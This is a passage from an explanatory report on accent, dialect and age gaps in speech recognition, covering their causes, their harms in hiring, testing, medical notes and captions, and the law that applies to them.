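An average error rate can hide this problem. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of the words in a dictated letter are specialist terms, and that a recogniser gets 40% of these wrong but only 3% of the other words:

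WER = 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 3% = 4.85%

The letter would seem almost as accurate as ordinary dictation, even though two in five of its most important terms are wrong. Tests of medical dictation should therefore report the error rate for specialist terms separately. Engineers can also give a recogniser a list of terms to expect.

Dictation and consultation are different tasks. A doctor who dictates speaks alone, close to a microphone, and often in complete sentences. Harrington and colleagues report that the best recogniser gets about 2% of words wrong in read speech and 5% to 12% in spontaneous speech. Dictation probably falls between the two, while a consultation is spontaneous speech.

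*ASR Under the Stethoscope* reports that in a consultation, clinicians usually speak in longer, well-organised statements, while patients often give shorter, softer and less certain replies. A recogniser could therefore do well on the doctor's technical sentences and badly on the patient's plain ones. The paper also cites a German study of clinical recordings by Just and colleagues (2025), which found higher error rates for speakers born outside Germany. A single error rate for the whole consultation would hide such differences.

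The speech of older Dutch people who discussed frailty with a chatbot suggests that plain words about health need not cause many recognition errors. Doctors' speech on the same subject could give a different result.

### Phrasing: police interviews and courts

Legal speech combines fixed formulas with ordinary talk. In England, a police officer begins an interview under caution with a set warning about the right to silence. Its words are common and their order never changes, so a decoder that has learned the text can predict almost all of it. The suspect's answers are much less predictable.

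Researchers can measure how predictable phrasing is without any sound. A language model reads a transcript and calculates the probability of each token from those before it. For n tokens, its perplexity is:

perplexity = exp(−(1 / n) × Σ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 50 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Cercas Curry and colleagues measured the perplexity of the lines in their film and television scripts. After controlling for race, they found that lower-class characters' lines had higher perplexity. For white characters, several of the class differences were statistically significant with two of the three language models. The models were given only text, so background noise cannot be the cause, but the words are those of scriptwriters.

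A decoder may replace an improbable phrase even when all its words are common, as the example of "I were like" showed. In a police interview, a suspect or witness is therefore more likely than the officer to be mistranscribed in this way when the officer's phrasing is closer to the standard variety.

The difference in phrasing adds to the problems caused by recording conditions. Harrington and colleagues list slang, emotional speech, overlapping speech and distance from the microphone among the known causes of errors, and a police interview can include all of them. To measure the effect of phrasing alone, researchers could have one person read both the officer's and the suspect's lines into the same microphone. Reading would remove emotion and interruptions, so any remaining gap would come mainly from the wording.

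### Delivery: air traffic control

Air traffic controllers use standard international phrases. They read out most numbers digit by digit, say "niner" for nine so that nobody mistakes it for five, and expect the pilot to repeat key instructions. A string of call signs and digits is improbable to a model trained on everyday text, but it would be highly predictable to one trained on controllers' speech, because the vocabulary is small and the word order is largely fixed.

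The delivery is harder to deal with. Messages are short, controllers may speak quickly when traffic is heavy, and the radio adds noise and narrows the range of frequencies, much as a telephone line does. *Voice of India* measured the effects of similar conditions in ordinary speech:

| Condition | Recogniser | Easier speech | Harder speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Amazon | 10.5% (over 5 seconds) | 18.7% (under 2 seconds) |
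| Length | Microsoft | 10.9% (over 5 seconds) | 18.6% (under 2 seconds) |
| Sound quality | Gemini 3 Pro | 13.4% (best quarter) | 23.4% (worst quarter) |
| Sound quality | ElevenLabs Scribe | 15.3% (best quarter) | 25.2% (worst quarter) |
| Speed | Indic Conformer | 24.8% (moderate) | 27.5% (very fast) |

Speaking very slowly raised the error rate as much as speaking very fast. Both had much smaller effects than utterance length and sound quality, though this comparison is rough because the figures come from different recognisers. If the same pattern holds in a control room, short messages and poor radio sound would cause more errors than how fast the controllers speak.

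Short recordings are hard to recognise mainly when they give the decoder little context, and a fixed phrasebook supplies some of that context, so it is uncertain whether controllers' short messages are harder to recognise. An error rate from a control room therefore reflects both the standard phrasing, which helps recognition, and the radio sound, which hurts it. Engineers could separate the two effects by having controllers read ordinary sentences over the radio and standard instructions into a good microphone.

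## What harm do uneven speech systems do?

Uneven recognition can deprive people of opportunities, services and accurate records, and make them feel that their way of speaking is wrong. The best-documented harm is the effort people make to be understood. The evidence on lost jobs and medical mistakes is thinner and consists mostly of allegations, experiments and inferences from error rates.

Lin and colleagues, following Kate Crawford and Solon Barocas, divide the harms into two kinds. Harms of allocation occur when a system withholds something of value, such as a job, a service or a correct record. Harms of standing lower a group's position in society, for example by treating its speech as deviant or unintelligible. A single error can cause both. If a recogniser garbles a candidate's answers in a job interview, she may not get the job, and the employer may also conclude that she speaks badly.

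### Job interviews

Some companies use AI to transcribe interview answers and score them for clarity, keywords or sentiment, according to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025). In June 2026 the American recruitment-software company Hirevue launched an AI interviewer that works by voice (Hirevue, 2026).

In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed claims against Hirevue and the software company Intuit on behalf of D.K., an Intuit employee, according to Bloomberg Government's *Intuit, HireVue Accused of AI Job Bias Against Deaf Woman* (2025). D.K. is a Pawnee and Deaf woman who speaks with a deaf accent.

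The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) describes two systems. The first was Intuit's own software, which measured how closely staff followed a script on the phone. It missed some of D.K.'s words and gave her a low score for departing from the script, although she had followed it. Intuit then moved her from phone calls to text chat. The second was Hirevue's video interview, which D.K. had to complete in 2024 when she applied for promotion. She asked for a human captioner but did not get one. Intuit turned her down, and its feedback included the advice to "practice active listening", which D.K. later called "deeply offensive" in a piece for the ACLU of Oklahoma.

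The evidence about the script score is more direct, because D.K. and her manager worked out that the software was mishearing her. For the interview, the ACLU relies largely on published error rates to argue that Hirevue's system probably transcribed her badly and marked her down. Hirevue has denied the allegations, according to New England Biz Law Update (2025).

Experiments show that accent can affect scores. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports on a University of Washington study of Google's and OpenAI's models, in which Chinese and Nigerian speakers got lower scores than American and British speakers reading the same text. The shared text rules out differences in content as the cause, but not differences in fluency or recording quality.

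*VIBE* (2026), a test of how much speech models' answers vary with the speaker's voice, found less bias when models reviewed job candidates than in other settings. On recordings of 24 non-native speakers of English, the average accent bias was 1.97 for reviewing candidates and 8.25 for giving advice.

Even a small bias matters when an employer takes only the top candidates. Suppose that scores in two groups follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that recognition errors lower the second group's average by 2 points. If the pass mark is set so that 10% of the first group pass, only 6.9% of the second group do. The second group's pass rate is then 69% of the first's, below the 80% that US agencies adopted in 1978 as a rule of thumb for detecting discrimination. If the pass mark is lowered so that half the first group pass, 42% of the second group do. The ratio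 is then 84%, so the same bias would go unnoticed by this test.

### Language and reading tests

Some English proficiency tests score speaking automatically. Lin and colleagues cite studies that found a test taker's first language affected the score, and infer that this can make it harder to reach the score required for university admission or a scholarship. Kwako (2023) warned in *Mitigating Gender and L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment* that such tests were prone to bias by gender and native language, and that few researchers had studied this bias.

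Bias is hard to define in an automated test of spoken English because the test is supposed to measure how well people speak. A group's lower average score is unfair only if its members speak English as well as people who score higher. Human examiners' scores are the obvious comparison, but examiners may be prejudiced about accents.

Schools also use speech recognition for oral reading tests, according to Axios. A recogniser that misrecognises a child's accent can report a reading mistake the child did not make. It can also hide a real mistake by writing the expected word instead of what the child said, as happened with the Dutch pupil who misread *schrapen*.

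### Medical notes

Doctors already use software that listens to consultations and writes the notes. Lin and colleagues report that medical dictation systems make more errors with doctors who are not native speakers, and list medication errors as a possible result. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, told Axios that misheard speech could lead to a misdiagnosis. Tests support the claim that accents lead to transcription errors, but the resulting harm to patients is inferred.

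A doctor who checks the note can catch an error before it does harm, but a busy doctor may miss one that looks plausible. The patient knows what was said but often never sees the draft.

### Captions

Captions are public, so an error can change what an audience thinks of the speaker. Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026) tested this in *Lost in Transcription* with 207 people in the United States, who watched one-minute extracts from talks by Indian entrepreneurs. Software gave each speaker either an American or an Indian accent without changing his appearance or words. Each viewer saw one extract with accurate captions and another with errors. The faulty captions came from Google Meet, the least accurate of the seven services the team tested, with an average word error rate of 31%.

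Viewers rated each speaker's delivery from 1 to 5, including how knowledgeable he seemed:

| Accent | Accurate subtitles | Faulty subtitles |
|---|---|---|
| Indian | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| American | 3.88 | 3.43 |

Errors lowered the ratings by about half a point for both accents, and viewers also thought less of the content. Viewers in this experiment did not penalise the Indian accent itself, but the harm would still be unequal in practice because recognisers make more errors with some accents than with others. The size of the effect is less certain, since a 31% error rate is high for clear speech, and captions with one wrong word in twenty might do little harm.

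Errors also harm people who depend on captions, including many deaf viewers, because they may not be able to tell when a caption differs from what the speaker said.

### Voice assistants for children and older people

The harm that voice assistants do to children and older people is mostly inferred from error rates. Error rates are high for young children and people with dementia, which suggests that the people who would find it hardest to rephrase a command have to do so most often. A failed command also matters more to someone who can't easily reach a light switch.

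Kadoma and colleagues describe a study in which older Black people struggled to get health information from Google Home and resorted to "cultural code switching", changing how they spoke to suit the device. Lin and colleagues note that voices change with age, so a bank that identifies people by voice may lock out older customers.

Zhang and colleagues found that newer versions of companies' speech recognisers did not consistently improve results for different groups of Dutch speakers or narrow the gaps between them. Someone who has learned which phrases a system recognises may have to relearn them after an update.

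Newer assistants respond directly to the sound of a voice, so they can treat people differently even when they recognise every word. *VIBE*'s results on advice point to this risk. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) found smaller effects. One model's helpfulness ratings differed by 0.59 points between Southern British and Eastern European accents, while another's varied by only 0.14 across accents. When a language model picked the best and worst answers, no accent did significantly worse than mainstream American English.

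### Changing one's speech to be understood

In 2021 Mengesha and colleagues used interviews and surveys to study how African Americans experience recognition errors. Participants felt that the technology was not designed for them, and described frustration and resignation. In a 2023 experiment described in *Unheard in the Digital Age* (2026), Black participants reported lower self-esteem after a voice assistant made many errors, while White participants did not.

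*This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) reports a larger study, conducted between 2023 and 2025, that surveyed 215 people: African Americans in Atlanta, Black and French Creole speakers on the Gulf Coast, mainly Caribbean Hispanic speakers in Miami Beach, and Native Americans in Tucson. The table shows what participants did when a recogniser failed. Participants in Atlanta were given a shorter list of options, so the figures marked with an asterisk come from the other three places.

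| Response | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Repeat the words | 82.8% |
| Speak louder* | 72.9% |
| Slow down* | 71.3% |
| Enunciate more* | 66.7% |
| Change the wording* | 59.7% |
| Stop using the technology | 49.8% |
| Imitate the voice assistant | 26.5% |
| Ask another person to do it | 21.9% |

Just over half (53.5%) also reported cultural, ethnic or racial exclusion. Some people blamed themselves even though they knew the system was at fault. A Navajo speaker in Tucson described voice technology as "not something that was made for me", but always wondered "what am I doing wrong".

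The study had no comparison group, and speakers of standard English also repeat themselves to machines, so the survey shows that the burden is common in these communities but not how much heavier it is than elsewhere. Liang and Wassink interpret the 49.8% as people who gave up the technology completely. But all participants said they used it regularly, so many of the 49.8% probably meant that they gave up on a particular task.

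If people speak more carefully to a speech system or give up on it, the system will make fewer errors in use than it would on their ordinary speech, and the company may underestimate the problem.

### What the law requires

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education from their voice or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the ban covers job applicants, and the medical exception does not allow employers to monitor staff for burnout. A call centre may not track its employees' emotions by voice, but the ban does not stop it from tracking its customers'. The ban also does not cover systems that use only written text, so an employer could still score the sentiment of an interview transcript, even if it contains recognition errors.

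The EU regulation amending the Act came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, and left the emotion ban in place. It added bans, effective 2 December, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent, according to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess job applicants or students as high-risk, and will require their developers to check training data for bias and allow for human oversight. These rules were due to apply in August 2026 but have been delayed until 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Until then, people in the EU have to rely on existing laws on discrimination and data protection.

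In the United States, the ACLU based D.K.'s complaint on Colorado's anti-discrimination law and two federal laws, the Americans with Disabilities Act and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. The agency that enforces the two federal laws has withdrawn its guidance on AI and workplace discrimination, HR Dive reported, but the laws still apply. A lawsuit over Workday's software for screening job applications is testing whether the supplier of a hiring tool can be liable as well as the employer. The case does not involve speech. A hearing on whether it can proceed as a class action is set for March 2027, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

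These laws protect some sociolects more than others. Title VII covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, but not social class. A working-class applicant whose speech a recogniser transcribes wrongly has a weaker claim than D.K., unless the errors also correlate with a protected characteristic.

### Collecting voices and labelling speakers

Remedies can do harm too. Recording more people from a badly served community is the obvious way to improve recognition, and many seem willing to help. In Liang and Wassink's survey, 75.5% of respondents would give voice samples and 6.6% refused. However, the respondents had already volunteered for a study of speech technology, so the general public may be less willing.

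The argument against collecting more recordings is that the community bears the risk while a company may get most of the benefit. A recording can identify a person, and someone could use it to clone their voice. Lin and colleagues describe companies that trained voice clones on actors' recordings without permission. Liang and Wassink cite work with Black and Brown communities that recommends payment and a share in decisions. Consent should also specify the use, since a person who agrees to help improve recognition of their dialect has not agreed to let a company sell a synthetic version of it.

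Labelling people by group has a similar trade-off. Without labels, nobody can calculate error rates for women, older people or the working class, so the gaps stay hidden. But labels can be crude. Lin and colleagues criticise collections that group Nigerian, Kenyan and Indian English together as "non-native", and software that classifies speakers as men or women by pitch. Asking speakers to describe themselves avoids such guesses but still creates a file of sensitive information that could leak.

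EU law treats ethnicity and health as special categories of data, which organisations may process only under certain conditions. The 2026 amendments broaden the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Income and occupation are not special categories, so researchers can collect them under the ordinary rules.

### Changing call-centre workers' accents

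Companies such as Sanas sell software that changes a call-centre worker's accent during the call. In 2025 Teleperformance, one of the world's largest call-centre operators, began using it for staff in India.

Supporters argue that accent-changing software helps customers understand the worker and reduces abuse. It could also spare workers the effort of imitating another accent for a whole shift, and open jobs to people employers would otherwise reject.

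Critics object that accent-changing software treats a worker's accent as a defect and gives customers even less practice in understanding it. Workers may also be unable to refuse the software. If it changes a word or flattens a worker's tone, the customer will blame the worker.

Kadoma and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt the benefit. They used similar software to give Indian speakers an American accent. When the subtitles were accurate, viewers rated the speakers no higher with an American accent than with an Indian one. But those viewers were watching short talks with subtitles, whereas a caller with a billing problem hears only the worker's voice. Researchers could test the software more fairly by comparing how often callers misunderstand or insult the same workers with it on and off, and by asking the workers which they prefer.

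## Do models overfit to the dominant way of speaking?

Speech recognisers mostly do not overfit in the strict sense. There is little evidence that they fail some groups because they have learned their training recordings too closely. More likely, they fail these groups because rare ways of speaking have little influence on training and because they represent some people's speech sounds less consistently. Non-standard grammar causes further errors.

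### Training on average error

Engineers train a recogniser by adjusting its internal weights to minimise its average loss. The loss on a recording is low when the model gives the correct transcript a high probability. For n recordings:

average loss = (1 / n) × Σ loss on recording i

If the recordings come from several groups, this is the same as:

average loss = Σ (share of group g) × (average loss on group g)

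A group therefore counts in proportion to its share of the recordings. As an invented example, suppose that 95% of the speech comes from group A and 5% from group B, and that training minimises the error rate directly. One possible model gets 4% of A's words and 30% of B's words wrong. Another gets 6% and 12% wrong. Their averages are:

0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 30% = 5.3%

0.95 × 6% + 0.05 × 12% = 6.3%

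Training selects the model with the 5.3% average, although its error rate for B is two and a half times the other model's. The other model would have the lower average only if B supplied more than 10% of the speech. The conflict disappears if a third model can achieve 4% for A and 12% for B.

### Overfitting and neglect

The 5.3% model has not overfitted, because it gets about 30% of B's words wrong both on the training recordings and with new speakers from the same group. An overfitted model would make few errors on the training recordings and many with new speakers. This model's error rate for B is high because reducing it would have caused too many errors with A.

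Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, produced both kinds of failure with photographs. They trained a network to tell blond hair from dark hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men, so the network could score well by associating blond hair with women. They compared ordinary training with a version that strongly penalised large weights, which makes it harder for a network to memorise its examples. The table shows the share of correct answers:

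| Training | All groups, new photos | Worst group, training photos | Worst group, new photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 99.9% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 95.8% | 40.4% | 37.8% |

With ordinary training, the network overfitted to the worst group's training photographs, classifying them almost perfectly but doing poorly on new ones. With the penalty, it got most of that group wrong even in training. Results on new photographs were almost equally bad in both cases, so testing a model on new people does not show whether it overfitted to a group's training examples or never learned to classify them. The remedy depends on which of these happened. For example, training to reduce the worst group's error did not help the network that had memorised its training photographs.

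Researchers would need a recogniser's training recordings to run this check on it, and OpenAI has not published Whisper's. But Whisper was trained on each recording only two or three times, so it is more likely to have learned too little about less common ways of speaking than to have memorised the recordings.

### Four possible causes

A gap between groups can have at least four causes, and each predicts something different:

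| Cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| True overfitting | Few errors on the group's training recordings, many on new speakers from the group |
| Under-representation | Many errors on both, which fall when the group supplies more of the training speech |
| A decoder that favours standard wording | Errors where the wording is non-standard, and no gap when everyone says the same words |
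| Speech that is harder for any listener | More errors by people who know the variety, and a gap that remains after equal training |

The causes can combine. A child's unusual grammar, for instance, may cause errors in a recogniser that already has trouble with the child's vowels.

Overfitting to a whole collection of recordings is easier to find than overfitting to one group of speakers. The wav2vec 2.0 model that Ginjala and colleagues tested had trained on audiobooks. Its error rate was 1.8% on new audiobook readers but 32.2% on the voice commands in Fair-speech, where every ethnic group had an error rate of about 26% or more. The model had learned one kind of speech, but the usual check, which tests it on new readers, would have missed this. Fine-tuning carries a similar risk, since a model fine-tuned on one collection of children's speech can fail on another.

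### Identical words from different speakers

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known test of whether words or sounds cause the gap. The researchers ran recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, matching the extracts by length and by the speaker's age and gender. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. More than half the words were wrong in 23% of the Black speakers' extracts and 1.6% of the white speakers'.

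The recognisers' vocabularies contained 98–99% of the words each group used, so vocabulary could not explain the difference. The Black speakers' sentences were also no harder to predict on average. The language model GPT-2 had a perplexity of 45 on their transcripts and 55 on the white speakers', probably in part because the Black speakers used fewer different words.

Koenecke and colleagues then found 206 pairs of identical phrases, such as "and my mother was a", that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said. All five recognisers made about twice as many errors when the speaker was Black. Microsoft's had an error rate of 13% for Black speakers and 7% for white speakers. Because the words were the same, Koenecke and colleagues attribute the gap to pronunciation and prosody, and suggest that the recognisers were trained on too little Black speech. The matched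 phrases support the explanation about pronunciation and prosody, but the study did not test the one about training data.

The Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and the white speakers in California, and the recordings came from two separate projects. Region or recording quality could therefore account for part of the gap. However, error rates also differed among the Black speakers, and they rose with the number of dialect features per word:

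| Place | Dialect features per word | Median error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rochester, New York | 0.047 | 20% |
| Washington, DC | 0.088 | 31% |
| Princeville, North Carolina | 0.19 | 38% |

Identical phrases also exclude differences in dialect grammar, so they can show that sound alone is enough to cause a gap, but they can't rule out that grammar adds to it. Koenecke and colleagues describe the gap on these phrases as equally large, which is true of the ratio of error rates. But Microsoft's gap fell from 12 percentage points on the full extracts to 6 on the phrases, so wording may matter too.

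### The Pacific Northwest study

Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, avoided the regional problem. They chose 16 long-term residents of the Pacific Northwest, four from each of four ethnic groups, who read a list of words in the frame "write … today". In 2022 they ran the recordings through four commercial recognisers:

| Speakers | Amazon | Apple | Google | IBM |
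|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7% | 14% | 16% | 21% |
| African American | 9% | 24% | 26% | 21% |
| Yakama (Native American) | 12% | 24% | 23% | 23% |
| Chicano | 13% | 24% | 21% | 35% |

The gaps persist with matched text, region and recording conditions, although four people per group is very few.

Scott and colleagues' counts are far too small to support their conclusion that particular vowel differences drive the errors, especially for African American speakers. The differences are whether a speaker pronounces "cot" and "caught" alike, and whether they pronounce "pin" and "pen" alike. Apple's recogniser made 1,854 errors on African American speakers, of which 10 coincided with one of these two vowel features and 3 with a shortened consonant group. In every ethnic group and with every recogniser, these three features together coincided with less than 1% of the errors.

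They also rescored the transcripts by speech sounds instead of whole words. This roughly halved the error rates, which they take as confirmation that the problem is acoustic. But scoring by sounds gives partial credit for a nearly correct word, whatever caused the error. Because everyone read the same list, the study could not test the effect of grammar or word choice.

### How much does wording add?

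Grammar does affect recognition when speakers choose their own words. Mojarad and Tang found that African American speakers' utterances with a missing "is" or "are" had error rates 9.7 to 13.6 points higher than those that included the verb. Shortened consonants mainly affected the word they occurred in, and when both features appeared in one utterance, their effects were additive.

One possible explanation is that the decoder favours standard wording. In Koenecke and colleagues' interviews, one person said "he a pastor". GPT-2's perplexity was 305 for this phrase and 67 for "he's a pastor", so a recogniser that assigned similar probabilities would tend to insert the verb. Serditova and Tang found many cases in Newcastle where a recogniser replaced dialect words with standard ones. *Kid-Whisper* (2023), which fine-tuned Whisper on children's speech, attributes some of the remaining errors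 to the decoder's difficulty with unusual grammar, though this is based on only a few examples.

But two of Mojarad and Tang's five systems were wav2vec 2.0 models with no separate text model, and the missing verb raised their error rates by 11 and 13 points, about as much as Whisper's, so the effect doesn't require a decoder like Whisper's. Mojarad and Tang cite research showing that wav2vec 2.0 also relies heavily on how predictable the text is, so an encoder can learn which wording is likely too. People who leave out the verb may also be speaking more casually in general, and their pronunciation may cause some of the errors.

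A stronger language model does not necessarily widen the gap between groups. Ginjala and colleagues tested nine recognisers: five that used a large language model as the decoder, three versions of Whisper, and the audiobook-trained wav2vec 2.0 model. Black speakers had the highest error rate with all nine. The ratio of the highest to the lowest error rate among ethnic groups ranged from 2.28 to 3.68 for the recognisers with large language models, compared with 3.13 to 4.04 for Whisper. These systems also differ in their encoders and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the decoder, but it is evidence against text-trained decoders being the main cause of the gap.

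Decoders can also fail by adding words when the sound is unfamiliar. On 511 recordings of people with Indian accents, Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 19.0%, and half of its errors were added words. Some were endless repetitions. In another case, it transcribed "grow sea monkeys" as "go and see what happens". All five recognisers with large language models added far fewer words on the same recordings. The speakers were reading a text in standard English, so non-standard wording did not cause the errors.

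### Where in the network the gap begins

If the problem began in the decoder, the encoder would represent everyone's speech equally well. *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?* (Herron, Hjuler and colleagues, 2026) tested this at each layer of eight encoders, where each layer transforms the output of the one below. Seven of the encoders were pretrained on audio without transcripts, and one came from Whisper-medium. All eight were frozen so that they could not learn further.

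They attached a probe to each layer, a simple decoder that turns the layer's numbers into text using only weighted sums. If a probe makes more errors with children than with adults, the layer probably represents children's speech less clearly. They trained and tested the probes on Sonos, a collection of voice commands from 1,038 speakers, and on Fair-speech, repeating each experiment five times. They also trained a second set of probes to identify the speaker.

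For each group, they subtracted the overall error rate from the group's error rate. The bias for a variable such as age is the average size of these differences, ignoring their sign:

bias = (1 / number of groups) × Σ |WER of g − WER of all|

If the overall error rate is 20% and two groups have rates of 18% and 28%, the differences are 2 and 8 points and the bias is 5 points.

The gaps appeared in the first layer of every encoder. The text probes did worst with non-native speakers and children (aged 9 to 16 in this collection) and best with adults over 42. Differences between men and women were negligible. In higher layers, overall recognition improved and the bias grew. In some encoders the bias peaked shortly before the best layer for recognition and then fell slightly, but the best layers were generally close to the most biased ones. In speaker identification, by contrast, the layers that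 identified people most accurately had the least bias.

Herron and colleagues then fine-tuned the encoders for recognition on English recordings made by volunteers and tested them again. Overall accuracy improved, but the bias hardly changed. The bias also persisted when the fine-tuning used the speaker's identity in the middle layers and was designed to erase it from the later ones.

The pretraining data made little difference. One encoder was trained on only 960 hours of English audiobooks, others on much larger English collections, one on 53 languages and one on 7,000 hours of French alone. All showed broadly the same pattern, including the bias against non-native speakers of English. On Sonos, the link between better recognition and greater bias was statistically significant for age, dialect and native language in almost every case. On Fair-speech, it was significant for ethnicity in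 every encoder.

### What the layers mean for the overfitting account

The French encoder is the strongest evidence against overfitting to standard English as the cause of the bias. Its pretraining contained no English, so it could not have overfitted to the way native English speakers talk. Herron and colleagues conclude that some groups' speech is probably inherently harder to model. They also say that pretraining introduces the bias, but if very different pretraining data produces the same bias, the content of that data cannot fully explain it.

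The case is weaker for children. Audiobooks and other large speech collections consist mostly of adult speech, whatever the language, so all eight encoders may have trained on too little children's speech. If so, their similar results do not show that the shortage is harmless.

Bias may also appear to grow in higher layers partly because of how it is measured. In the lowest layers, recognition fails almost completely for everyone, which leaves little room for groups to differ. Similarly, when Ginjala and colleagues blanked out 30% of each recording, error rates rose sharply and the ratio between the best and worst ethnic groups shrank for every recogniser. The low layers may therefore already treat groups unequally, but the probe cannot show how much.

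Herron and colleagues fine-tuned on general recordings, not on speech from the groups whose speech was recognized poorly, so their result doesn't rule out that other fine-tuning could help.

### The limits of linear probes

A linear probe can use only information that a weighted sum can extract, so a poor score does not prove that the information is absent. A layer may hold a child's vowel in a more complicated form that the probe misses but a full decoder with many layers might recover. Herron and colleagues accept this but doubt that a deeper decoder would remove the bias, since complete recognisers have similar gaps.

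They also argue that probes are too simple to learn much bias of their own. That is less certain, because training a probe also minimises average error, so a probe trained mostly on adult native speakers may work best for those speakers.

Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026) dealt with this objection in a companion study, *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings of self-supervised speech recognition*, by controlling whose speech each probe was trained on. They used 951 speakers from the Sonos dataset and six encoders. They trained each probe to identify a single speech sound, using speakers either from one group or in equal numbers from each group, and kept the total number of speakers the same.

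The design separates consistent errors from scattered ones. If an encoder consistently puts children's "ee" in the wrong place, a probe trained on children can learn that place and should do better with them, but if the encoder scatters children's "ee" widely, no single correction will work. Overfitting to adult speech should produce at least some consistent misplacement.

Probes trained only on children's speech did not help any group, including children, while those trained only on adults' speech did help adults. Training only on African American speakers did not help that group either, although only 98 speakers had an ethnicity label. Asian, Latino and native speakers gained slightly from probes trained on their own group, mostly in the early layers, and some sounds also showed signs of being misplaced. But in the layers that worked best, the same groups did worst no matter whose speech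 the probe was trained on.

Herron and colleagues also measured the scatter directly. For 30 examples of each sound from the same speaker, they calculated the distance from each example to the three most similar ones. The examples were further apart for children than for adults, and for African American than for white speakers. Sounds with more scatter were also harder to recognise in every encoder. However, software had located the sounds in the recordings, and if it was less accurate with children, its errors would have increased their scatter.

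This fits an earlier finding by Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026), in *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models*, that ordinary fine-tuning for recognition already discards much of the phonetic information about a speaker's group. Erasing more of it would not make scattered sounds more consistent.

The scatter may arise because children pronounce the same sound in more varied ways, or because the encoder had too few examples to learn which differences between their pronunciations to ignore.

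### Is the speech harder for people too?

In *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), professional transcribers had an error rate of 5.9% on telephone calls between strangers and 11.3% on calls between friends and family. Jurafsky and Martin give almost the same rates for good recognisers, 5.8% and 11%. Much of the extra difficulty of casual speech is therefore not specific to machines.

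Individual speaking habits also contribute to differences in recognition. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (Wormald and Harrington, 2026) found that hesitations and imprecise articulation helped explain why recognition was unusually good or bad for some of the 13 men it studied, all speakers of non-standard British varieties. Such habits may differ between groups, but they also vary widely within a group.

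For children, the answer depends on age. *Does the Use of Crowdsourced Listeners Yield Different Speech Intelligibility Results* found that adults' understanding of typically developing children approached 100% after the age of five. Some errors with toddlers and preschoolers could therefore occur because their speech is hard for any listener to understand, but that is a poor explanation for the 17.5% error rate that Singh and colleagues found with Whisper for fourth-graders. The studies used different children and scoring methods, but the contrast is large.

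Recognisers can also rely on context more than people do. Mojarad and Tang cite a 2026 experiment by Magaro and colleagues in which three recognisers outperformed human listeners on coherent sentences but only matched them when the words were scrambled. When a speaker's grammar differs from its training data, a recogniser may lose the contextual advantage that makes up for its weaker processing of sounds.

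A fair comparison between speech recognisers and human listeners needs listeners who know the variety. Someone who has rarely heard Newcastle English may mishear it for the same reason as a recogniser trained on little of it.

### Giving a group more weight

If under-representation causes a gap, raising the group's share in training (the 5% in the 95/5 example) should narrow it. Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, tried this at Amazon by training more often on existing recordings from under-represented groups. Both this and giving the model information about the speaker's group narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-recognized groups without reducing overall accuracy.

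*Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) describes a related approach, in which software selected recordings likely to contain African American English for fine-tuning. This reduced the error rate for speakers of African American English by 7.7% and the gap between them and speakers of mainstream American English by 38.9%. Under-representation must therefore have caused part of the gap, but about three-fifths of it remained. The earlier LibriSpeech experiments also suggest that under-representation raises error rates, since leaving women out of training raised theirs sharply.

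A group that supplies more of the training speech is not always recognized better. Dutch men supplied more than women but still had more recognition errors. Mojarad and Tang also cite a study of Irish in which training data balanced by dialect still led to unequal results.

To test whether the scatter in children's sounds comes from too little training data or from children's speech being harder to learn, researchers could pretrain the same encoder twice on the same total amount of speech, once with the usual small share from children and once with equal amounts from children and adults. If the scatter shrank to the adult level with equal amounts, the small share would be the cause. If it barely changed, children's speech would be harder for this kind of model to learn, and adding more of it would bring only limited gains.

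## Do larger models, more data or fairer training close the gap?

Larger models and more training data have reduced errors for most groups of speakers but have not reliably closed the gaps between groups. Training methods designed for fairness can help the group with the most errors, but some narrow the relative gap while making recognition slightly worse for nearly everyone.

### Sixteen systems over four years

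*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the gap shrinks as new systems appear. The team ran 16 recognisers released between October 2021 and November 2025 on eight datasets of English spoken in different accents. Many of the speakers had learned English as a second language. In each dataset, the team compared a standard accent, usually mainstream American English, with the accent with the highest average error rate.

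Averaged over the 16 systems, the gap ranged from 9 percentage points, between Irish and standard southern British English, to 26 points, between Vietnamese-accented and mainstream American English. It shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight datasets. In one, the system that did best with Vietnamese speakers still had a gap of 10 points. In the other, which covers the British Isles, the gap grew again with the most recent releases and ended at about its average for the whole period.

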